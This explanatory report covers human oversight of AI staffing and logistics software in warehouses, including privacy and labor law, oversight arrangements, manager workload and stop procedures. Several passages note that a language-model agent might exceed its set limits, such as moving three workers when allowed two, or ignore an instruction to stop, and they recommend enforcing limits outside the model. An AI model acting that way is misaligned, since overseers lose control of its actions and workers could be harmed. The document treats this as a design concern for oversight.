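Amazon appealed, and on December 23, 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court overturned key findings and held that certain tools for tracking productivity in real time were lawful. Employers in France therefore have more freedom to use live work rates than the original decision suggested. But the court upheld almost half the fine, so it did not clear everything Amazon had done. Choosing people by their current rate is probably legally safer than ranking them on a long personal history.

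Italy's regulator barred Amazon's logistics unit from using personal information on 1,800 employees at its center in Passo Corese, near Rome. Reuters' *L'autorité de surveillance italienne interdit à l'unité logistique d'Amazon d'utiliser les données* reports that the files covered medical conditions, strikes, union activity and workers' families, and that many managers could see them. The regulator said employers may not process data irrelevant to a worker's professional skills.

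A system with no record of a worker's back injury may send him to lift televisions, but putting his medical history into the system would expose it to people who have no right to see it. It is better to record only the restriction, such as "no lifting over 20 pounds until May 3". The software can then rule out the move without revealing the diagnosis to anyone on the floor.

### What European employers must tell workers or ask them

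Article 26 of the AI Act requires an employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act doesn't require the employer to ask for their views or agreement, and even the duty to inform may not apply if the system outputs only "move two people".

The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work applies whether or not the software names the workers to be moved. It requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect health and safety, to consider a worker's capabilities when assigning a task, and to provide safety training when someone transfers or changes jobs. It isn't clear that moving someone for an hour counts as a change of job. Still, the directive addresses the main dangers of staffing advice more directly than the AI Act does.

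National laws can go further. In Germany, an employer needs its works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance, so the council could demand limits on how often the software moves the same person. French employers must consult their works council about new technology, and in February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended one company's use of new AI tools until it had finished consulting its council. That company was not a warehouse operator, but the duty applies across industries.

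### Quotas and firing in the United States

The United States has no federal law on staffing recommendations and no specific ergonomics standard. The government has to rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognized hazards, as it did in the Amazon cases. The maximum penalty was just over $16,000 for each serious violation when the Senate HELP Committee published its report. The committee's staff recommended bills that would require an ergonomics standard and regulate quotas nationally.

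By one count, four states had warehouse quota laws in December 2024. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota that applies to them and the penalties for missing it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety laws. Workers can also ask for their own speed data.

In June 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it had no fixed quotas, because it judges individuals over a long period against the performance of the whole site. The law covers only work standards that can lead to punishment. If software moves one packer and the other 29 each have to handle 16 more parcels an hour, no quota has changed. A worker who moves to sorting may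 come under a different quota and is entitled to know what it is, but the law doesn't regulate the decision to move them.

California's newest law also does not cover that decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the result, and the employee must get written notice and can ask for a description of the data used. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over it. The state can impose a penalty of $500 per violation.

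An earlier, broader version of the bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, covered nearly all employment decisions, including job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. HR Dive reported that Newsom objected to its notice requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

One part of SB 947 covers staffing advice. It defines automated systems to include those whose recommendations assist human judgment and materially affect people, and it bars employers from using such systems to violate any labor or safety law. An employer that followed advice to put an untrained worker on a forklift could therefore violate SB 947 as well as the safety rules. But a move that only makes the work faster and more tiring may not break any rule.

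The law could also matter after a move goes badly. Suppose software sends a packer to sorting, where they handle 150 parcels an hour instead of the usual 270, and a second program flags them for discipline. A person must then corroborate the result, but SB 947 allows the reviewer to use the same data as the program. Those data would confirm the rate of 150 parcels an hour, but they might not show that the worker hadn't sorted for months and had moved on the first program's advice. In that case, the reviewer could approve an unfair penalty and still comply with the law.

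## Which oversight arrangement suits which decision

A warehouse can divide decisions between software and people differently for each type of decision. Having a manager approve every recommendation works badly when there are too many to check, and it wastes time when mistakes are minor and easy to reverse.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the manager must know | Who should answer for the result |
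|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | The manager | That there is a problem worth asking about | The manager |
| Advice sent for approval | The manager | Whether the evidence matches the floor | The manager, for anything there was time to check; the product team, for the data and arithmetic |
| Action unless vetoed in time | The software, if the manager doesn't respond | That a countdown is running and what happens when it ends | The executive who chose the countdown, unless the manager saw the message and had time to refuse |
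| Action within fixed limits | The software, inside limits that people set | When to step in | Whoever approved the limits |
| Enforcement with exceptions | The software, and whoever rules on exceptions | Which facts justify an exception and how to report them | The executive who ordered enforcement |

The last column assigns responsibility to the person who could have changed the outcome. Fixed limits restrict what the software can do alone, and the manager can still step in. Under enforcement, the manager has to carry out the software's choice unless someone grants an exception.

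The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority revised in May 2026, describes four levels of human involvement, from reviewing every action to only observing. These levels describe how closely people control an agent, so none of them corresponds to enforcement, which concerns how far an agent's output binds people.

A system that gives advice only when asked doesn't interrupt anyone, but a manager who hasn't noticed a growing queue won't ask about it. This arrangement therefore suits planning questions, such as tomorrow's staffing, better than sudden faults.

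Approval fails when managers click through requests without checking them, or when good advice expires before they reach it. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how fast they respond, since few overrides or very quick responses may mean that nobody is checking. Planting errors to see whether managers catch them would test this more directly. IMDA also recommends blocking an action when the agent can't reach anyone to approve it. Blocking a staffing move is usually safe because everyone stays where they are, but parcels pile up if nothing is done about a jammed conveyor, so the company has to choose a safe default for each type of decision.

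A veto is useful only if the manager has time to use it. If the manager needs a minute to notice a message and three minutes to check the floor, a two-minute countdown ends before they can find a reason to refuse. One solution is to start the countdown when the manager opens the message and cancel the action if nobody opens it.

Fixed limits can fail even when every action stays within them. With a limit of two people per move, software that acts every three minutes could still move 40 people an hour, so the company also needs limits per worker and per shift. Two agents can also work against each other, for example if one sends people to a sorting lane just as the other closes it for maintenance.

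Software may break its limits too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, published a paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). A summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), lists two common mistakes: believing that automated systems always stay within set boundaries, and that they reliably hand control to people in unusual situations. A language model told to move no more than two people might still move three. IMDA prefers limits that don't depend on the model following instructions. In a warehouse, the program that sends out assignments could reject the third move.

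Enforcing a move fails when getting an exception takes longer than the move itself. If a worker can reach sorting in five minutes and the manager waits ten minutes for an answer, the answer comes too late to stop the move. A faster method is to suspend the move as soon as the manager reports a reason and check the reason afterwards.

### Four tests for a decision

To choose among these arrangements, a company can ask whether someone can undo the decision, whether there is time to check it, whether the manager knows something that isn't in the data, and who bears the harm if the decision is wrong.

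Dayos, a software company in an IMDA case study, used similar questions for its own IT support. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the fault but an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10 percent, such as security changes. The case study doesn't include error rates for any of these groups.

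Dayos didn't address who would bear the harm or what a reviewer might know that the agent doesn't. Both matter more in a warehouse, where the person harmed by a bad move is often not the one who approved it.

A decision can be harder to undo than it looks on the screen, and some results, such as a strained back, can't be undone at all. A manager can cancel a move of two sorters with one click, but if each has already walked for five minutes, their round trips take 20 minutes of labor in total. At 270 parcels an hour per sorter, that is enough time to sort 90 parcels.

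| Decision | Can someone undo it? | Time to check | What the manager may know | Who bears the harm | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ordering a pick queue | Yes, until a picker starts on it | Seconds | A late truck or a special order | Mainly the company and customers | Action within fixed limits |
| Moving people | Partly | A few minutes | Injuries, skills, equipment faults | The workers who move and those who stay | Approval, with the manager choosing who moves |
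| Closing a conveyor lane | Yes, but a backlog remains | Seconds in danger, otherwise minutes | Whether a jam is clearing | Nearby workers and the company | Automatic stop in danger, otherwise approval |
| Postponing maintenance | Only until the machine fails | Hours or days | Odd noises, recent repairs | Technicians, nearby workers and the company | Approval by the maintenance lead |
| Changing work pace | The pace, but not injuries | Days | Signs of fatigue | Workers | Advice on request, with a safety specialist and workers involved |

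Reordering a pick queue suits automatic action because the software can restore the previous sequence almost instantly. Limits on these changes should keep orders from missing their trucks and stop the software from giving one picker all the heavy items.

Stopping a conveyor lane and restarting it need different oversight arrangements. If a lane that carries 1,800 parcels an hour jams, a buffer with room for 100 fills in 200 seconds, so software may have to stop the flow before a manager can look. Restarting is less urgent but more dangerous, because someone may have a hand in the machinery, so a person at the lane should first confirm that it is clear.

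The risk from short maintenance postponements adds up. If a worn part has a 1 percent chance of failing each day, seven one-day postponements bring the total chance to nearly 7 percent, although each request to postpone shows only 1 percent. The maintenance lead should see how long the job has already waited.

A change in the pace of work is rarely urgent enough to justify skipping the discussion. But a staffing move can also change the pace, as in the packing example, where moving one packer raised the others' rate from 180 to about 196 parcels an hour. Software should flag a move as a pace decision once it pushes anyone past a set rate. Otherwise a company could speed up the work through a series of approved moves without anyone deciding to do so.

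### The manager's attention budget

Approval works only if managers have time for it. Suppose software sends advice every three minutes, about as often as the program in Amazon's pilot recalculates staffing, and each message proposes three moves. That makes 20 messages and 60 moves an hour. If each move takes two minutes to check, the manager needs

20 × 3 × 2 = 120 minutes of checking per hour

Two managers would have to do nothing else. A manager who could spare ten minutes an hour would check five of the 60 moves.

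Sending advice in batches every 15 minutes saves checking time only if it drops repeats and moves that cancel each other out, such as sending a packer to sorting at 2:03 and back at 2:09. Otherwise, four batches of 15 moves still take 120 minutes to check. For this table, we assume that batching removes 60 percent of the moves this way, and that half of the rest fall below a minimum predicted gain of 50 parcels. The last row adds a minimum stay of two hours after each move, in a building where 12 people know both jobs.

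| Setting | Moves per hour | Minutes of checking per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three moves every three minutes | 60 | 120 |
| Batches every 15 minutes, without repeats and reversals | 24 | 48 |
| The same, with a minimum gain | 12 | 24 |
| The same, with a two-hour minimum stay | At most 6 on average | 12 |

Only the minimum stay guarantees a limit on how many moves the system recommends. On a chaotic day, when managers have the least time to review recommendations, fewer moves may cancel each other out and more may exceed the minimum gain, so the other two rules may filter out fewer moves.

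These settings also have drawbacks. With 15-minute batches, managers hear about a problem seven and a half minutes late on average, so urgent advice has to bypass the batch. The minimum gain should apply to a whole plan rather than to each move, because moving Ana may be worthless unless Ben takes her place. A minimum stay can prolong a mistaken move, so managers must be able to send someone back at once. The minimum stay should also never keep a worker at a heavy station when it is time to rotate.

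Managers can also save time by approving a rule once instead of approving every move. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, lets users approve changes to files for a single session. Users can approve some commands for longer, but they must approve again if a command of that type looks suspicious. A warehouse manager could similarly let software move up to two packers to sorting until 4:00, as long as packers are waiting for work. The permission should end early if the label printer breaks.

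The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload per shift for people who oversee such systems, and no other tasks while they are overseeing. Few warehouse managers could put their other work aside to do this. A company could hire a dedicated reviewer instead, but someone who looks at a screen all day would soon know less about the warehouse floor than the managers do.

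### What companies already let agents decide

Many companies expect to give AI more authority. *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028* (Peachey, 2026) describes a study by the warehouse software company Mecalux and the Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries took part. According to MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies*, 57 percent of companies expect AI to make or carry out over a quarter of the day-to-day decisions in their warehouses on its own by 2028.

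Mecalux has an interest in the results because it sells warehouse management systems, and companies may buy more of them if they believe their competitors are automating. *Smarter Warehouses* (MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, 2025) names Mecalux as a founding research partner of the lab. The figures could still be right, but they are predictions.

In the survey, agents decide on inventory movements without human approval in 51 percent of the agentic uses and on data corrections in 42 percent, but they may make commitments to customers in only 22 percent and financial decisions in 12 percent. This broadly fits the test of whether someone can undo a decision, since it is usually easier to move stock back than to withdraw a promise to a customer. In the most common arrangement, AI acts within defined limits while employees monitor it and can step in. MHL News gives no figure for decisions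 about moving workers.

The share of decisions that AI makes is a poor measure of its power. Software that re-orders a pick queue every minute makes 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If managers in the same building decide on 40 staffing moves during that shift, the software makes 92 percent of these decisions but none of the ones about staffing.

Evidence of benefits is weaker than the adoption figures suggest. Respondents reported at least moderate improvement in 81 percent of agentic uses, but significant, measured and documented gains in only 36 percent. Companies with comprehensive, enforced AI governance reported such gains about twice as often as others (46 versus 23 percent). The study's report describes this as an association, not proof that governance caused the gains. Documenting results is part of good governance, so these companies may simply keep better records.

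*Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations*, in MHL News, reports that 22 percent of organizations surveyed by Capgemini, a consulting firm that also sells AI services, had piloted or introduced AI agents in their supply chains. In the MIT and Mecalux survey, 56 percent reported large-scale or full use of agentic AI. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so neither is a reliable count of how many warehouses use agents. Of the 1,000 senior executives Capgemini surveyed, 25 percent expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37 percent in 2025, and 84 percent said people must keep the authority to validate AI decisions.

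### Enforcement or discretion

With enforcement, nobody has to check 60 moves an hour. It also applies the same rules on every shift, keeps linked moves together and stops managers from holding on to workers to protect their own area's results. These are real advantages if the records contain most of what matters, mistakes are small and reversible, and a trial has shown that the software chooses better than the managers do. The company must also be sure the moves are safe for workers, and in Europe it may not be able to enforce moves that name individuals.

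The best argument for discretion is that managers see things nobody has recorded, such as a broken printer or an exhausted worker, and can act on them immediately. It is also fairer to hold managers responsible for decisions they could have refused. But discretion helps only if managers have time to check the advice and, under the break-even formula, they catch enough errors to make up for the good advice they reject. Their targets must also depend on the whole building's output, not just their own area's.

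A good exception process can do better than either. Suppose managers with full discretion would override 10 of every 100 recommendations. Four of these overrides rest on facts the software lacks and save $120 each, while six protect local targets and cost $30 each. Compared with strict enforcement, full discretion gains

4 × $120 − 6 × $30 = $300

If an exception process allows three of the useful overrides and one of the self-serving ones, it gains $330, minus the cost of handling the requests. If it is so slow that only one useful override gets through, the gain falls to $90, and full discretion is much better.

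### Stopping the system and working without it

Under any of these arrangements, someone in the building must be able to stop the software. The EDPS checklist includes formal "stop-the-line" authority, which lets the people who oversee a system halt all of it without risk of reprisal. According to the same checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be in use. If managers have to stop a staffing program every week, the company should fix or withdraw it.

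The stop procedure also has to cover workers who are already on their way to another station. A sensible default is that workers who haven't left stay put, those already walking check with the nearest manager, and no new assignments go out until a named person restarts the system. The stop control should disconnect the program that sends assignments, since a language model might not follow an instruction to stop. IMDA recommends testing restrictions by attempting actions they should block. A warehouse could stop the system on a quiet day and check whether any assignment still reaches a worker's scanner.

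Managers will hesitate to stop the software if they can't run a shift without it. EDPS recommends periodically testing the decisions people make without the system, and IMDA warns that when an agent fails, staff may no longer know how to perform critical processes by hand. In a drill, a manager could assign people for an hour using headcounts and radio reports, while someone records how long it takes to get enough workers to every stage.

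The drill should include switching the software back on. After people have been moved by radio for an hour, the software's records will still show them at their old stations. Unless someone corrects those records first, its initial recommendations will be wrong.

### Responsibility for a bad move

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

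An approve button can put a warehouse manager in the position Elish describes, blamed for an accident they had little control over. Suppose a manager with 60 moves an hour to approve accepts one without checking it, and a worker gets hurt. If the log contains only the manager's name and the time, the accident looks like one person's carelessness. The log should also record what the screen showed, how long the manager had and how many other requests were waiting. Elish's argument doesn't excuse a manager who had time to check but ignored a worker's warning. That manager did have control and deserves much of the blame.

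Naming the people in charge beforehand makes it easier to assign responsibility fairly. IMDA suggests that senior leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. A warehouse should add someone responsible for physical safety, a role missing from IMDA's list. It should also name who on each shift can refuse a move, grant an exception or stop the system. EDPS recommends a documented way to resolve disagreements, including when a person disagrees with an output that has a high confidence score. If a staffing move is disputed, workers could usually stay where they are until someone has decided.

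Managers also need protection when they have a good reason to override the software. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025) summarizes the EDPS's advice that people who oversee such systems should be able to act without fear of repercussions. A company could promise not to penalize overrides made for honest, checkable reasons, even if output then falls. Some managers might abuse this, but the company could look for patterns across many overrides and stop protecting anyone who invents reasons.

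Workers also need a way to object. The EDPS checklist includes an accessible way for affected people to appeal, but an appeal heard next week doesn't help someone who has to lift televisions now. A packer whose back hurts should be able to refuse the move on the spot, and the software shouldn't count the delay against her.
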